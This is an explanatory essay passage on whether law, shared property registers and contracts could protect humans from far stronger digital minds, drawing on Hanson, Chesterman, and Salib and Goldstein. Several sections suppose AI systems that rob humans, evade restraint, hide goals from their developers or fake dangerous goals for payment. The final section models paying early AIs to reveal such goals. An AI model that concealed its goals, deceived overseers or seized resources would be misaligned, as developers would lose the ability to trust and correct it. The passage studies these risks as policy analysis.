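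Retirees choose among existing countries whose laws already protect other people like them, but humans would be relying on a legal system that nobody has tested with such unequal members. Law would also give humans less than shared values could. An AI that wanted people to flourish might devote a large part of the economy to them, whereas a law-abiding AI would only leave them what they owned, so a person with no savings would get nothing.

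*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how law might hold among very unequal minds. Under law, members of a large group commit to side with whoever is attacked, so a strong robber faces a much stronger coalition. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority first, and each attempt to recruit someone risks exposure and punishment. This does not depend on kindness, so it could also restrain digital minds that cared nothing for people.

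The looters would also set a precedent that could be used against other owners. Hanson's retired uploads would face this danger if others seized human savings. If humans owned a ten-thousandth of all wealth, taking it would make everyone else about 0.01% richer. That would be a bad bargain for any digital mind whose chance of later losing everything rose by more than 0.01 percentage points as a result. Newer systems would keep overtaking older ones, so a mind among the strongest this year might in five years need the same protection as humans.

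A digital mind that could keep improving itself might not need this protection, because it might expect always to be among the strongest. The argument also fails if one system is more powerful than all the others combined, and it is weak if three or four systems hold most of the power, because they could easily agree to rob the rest. It works best with millions of digital minds of similar strength. Humans would then be safer, despite being weak, because so many minds would find it hard to conspire against them.

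The clear difference between human bodies and computers weakens Hanson's case for shared courts. It would also make conspiracy easier, because everyone could guess which side the others would take. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore warns against separate laws for the two groups, and suggests that humans would be safer among many kinds of robot and part-human minds. Several other safeguards raise the same concern. An Earth reserve and laws that deny personhood to AI both separate humans from digital minds. Salib and Goldstein would put AI systems under the same contract law as people, but their bans on copying and self-improvement would apply only to AI.

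The legal distinction between humans and AI systems matters most in property law, so governments could blur it there while keeping special safety rules for powerful systems. People and AI systems could own shares in the same funds, with one register that did not record which owners were biological. A government that wanted to seize humans' property would then have to identify the human owners and separate their holdings from those of AI systems. A superintelligence could probably do that, but others would have more chance to notice.

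### Who would write the law

Humans might write excellent laws and then lose the power to enforce or amend them. Chesterman asks whether the human legal order would remain sovereign if superintelligence appeared. Licences, fines and prison sentences work because a state can force people to obey. A superintelligence might predict and block every attempt to restrain it, or persuade officials to take its side. He thinks humans may eventually have to ask whether AI systems recognise them in law.

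Chesterman describes four options for governments:

- Reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions.
- Make it a crime to build self-aware or self-copying machines.
- Let AI systems act on behalf of humans in limited fields, without becoming legal persons.
- Agree on an international charter, so that no country changes the status of AI alone.

The first three could make it easier to hold developers responsible now, but none would bind a digital majority that controlled the courts. Reserving legal personality for humans could also set a dangerous example. Digital minds that had lived under a law barring a whole class of thinking beings from owning anything might keep the rule and reverse the classes. Uploads would be especially likely to resent such a law. When Hanson asked his students what should happen if he became a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges.

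Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on giving AI systems political rights such as the vote. They point out that courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and for immigrants who cannot vote, and that governments rarely tax these groups so heavily that their contract rights become worthless, because both sides would lose the gains from trade. In a digital civilisation, humans could be the residents who cannot vote. They would be less secure than foreigners are today if they had little to sell and no home government to complain on their behalf.

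Constitutional protection would probably delay a hostile majority without stopping it. South Africa's constitution of 1910 protected the right of Coloured (mixed-race) men in the Cape to vote, and Parliament could remove that right only if two-thirds of both houses, sitting together, agreed. In 1951 the government used an ordinary majority to pass a law removing it, but the courts struck the law down. The government then enlarged the Senate, filled the new seats with its supporters, and got its two-thirds majority in 1956.

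The courts delayed the change for about five years. If digital minds ran a thousand times faster than people, a dispute that felt as long to them would end in less than two calendar days, before most humans had heard of it. A waiting period set in calendar years, like the one suggested for an Earth reserve, would help. But people would still need allies among the digital minds, as the Coloured voters needed allies in Parliament.

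### Agreements with early AI systems

Early AI systems could become such allies, because they would want protection from stronger successors. While these early systems are still weak, humans could offer them a lasting reward for cooperating. For example, a company might promise an AI a share of future wealth for admitting that it has goals its developers did not intend, and then helping to catch other systems that are hiding theirs.

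Suppose the AI thinks it has a chance *q* of seizing everything, and a chance *h* that humans will keep their promise. If it values resources in proportion to their amount and gets nothing if it fails, it should accept a share *s* when

*s* × *h* > *q*

If *q* is 1% and *h* is 50%, the company has to offer more than 2%. If *h* is 90% instead, the AI would accept anything above about 1.1%. With *h* at 50%, the company has to offer more than 60% if *q* rises to 30%, and no offer is large enough once *q* is above 50%. Humans would therefore get the best terms by making agreements early and making their promises believable.

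Under present law, *h* should be low, because an owner can promise an AI part of its earnings and then keep the money, and the AI cannot sue. Rights to own property and enforce contracts would help. Until governments grant them, a company could put money into a trust whose human trustees had a legal duty to spend it as agreed. The company would also have to preserve a copy of the AI, or at least a record of what it wanted, so that deleting the system did not cancel the debt.

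The form of the reward would affect how long the AI had a reason to support the law. After a single payment, it might have little left to lose. An AI that received yearly payments from a fund that also paid human pensions would lose its income if anyone robbed the fund. The fund would need to be large enough for the AI to care about, and the AI would have to be patient enough to wait for each payment.

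Such offers would also attract dishonest claims. A system might pretend to have dangerous goals to collect the reward, so the company would have to pay only for information it could check. One AI also could not make promises for the others. A later system might have no agreement with humans and no interest in the fund. The early systems could try to stop it from taking their property and the humans' property, but they might no longer be strong enough.
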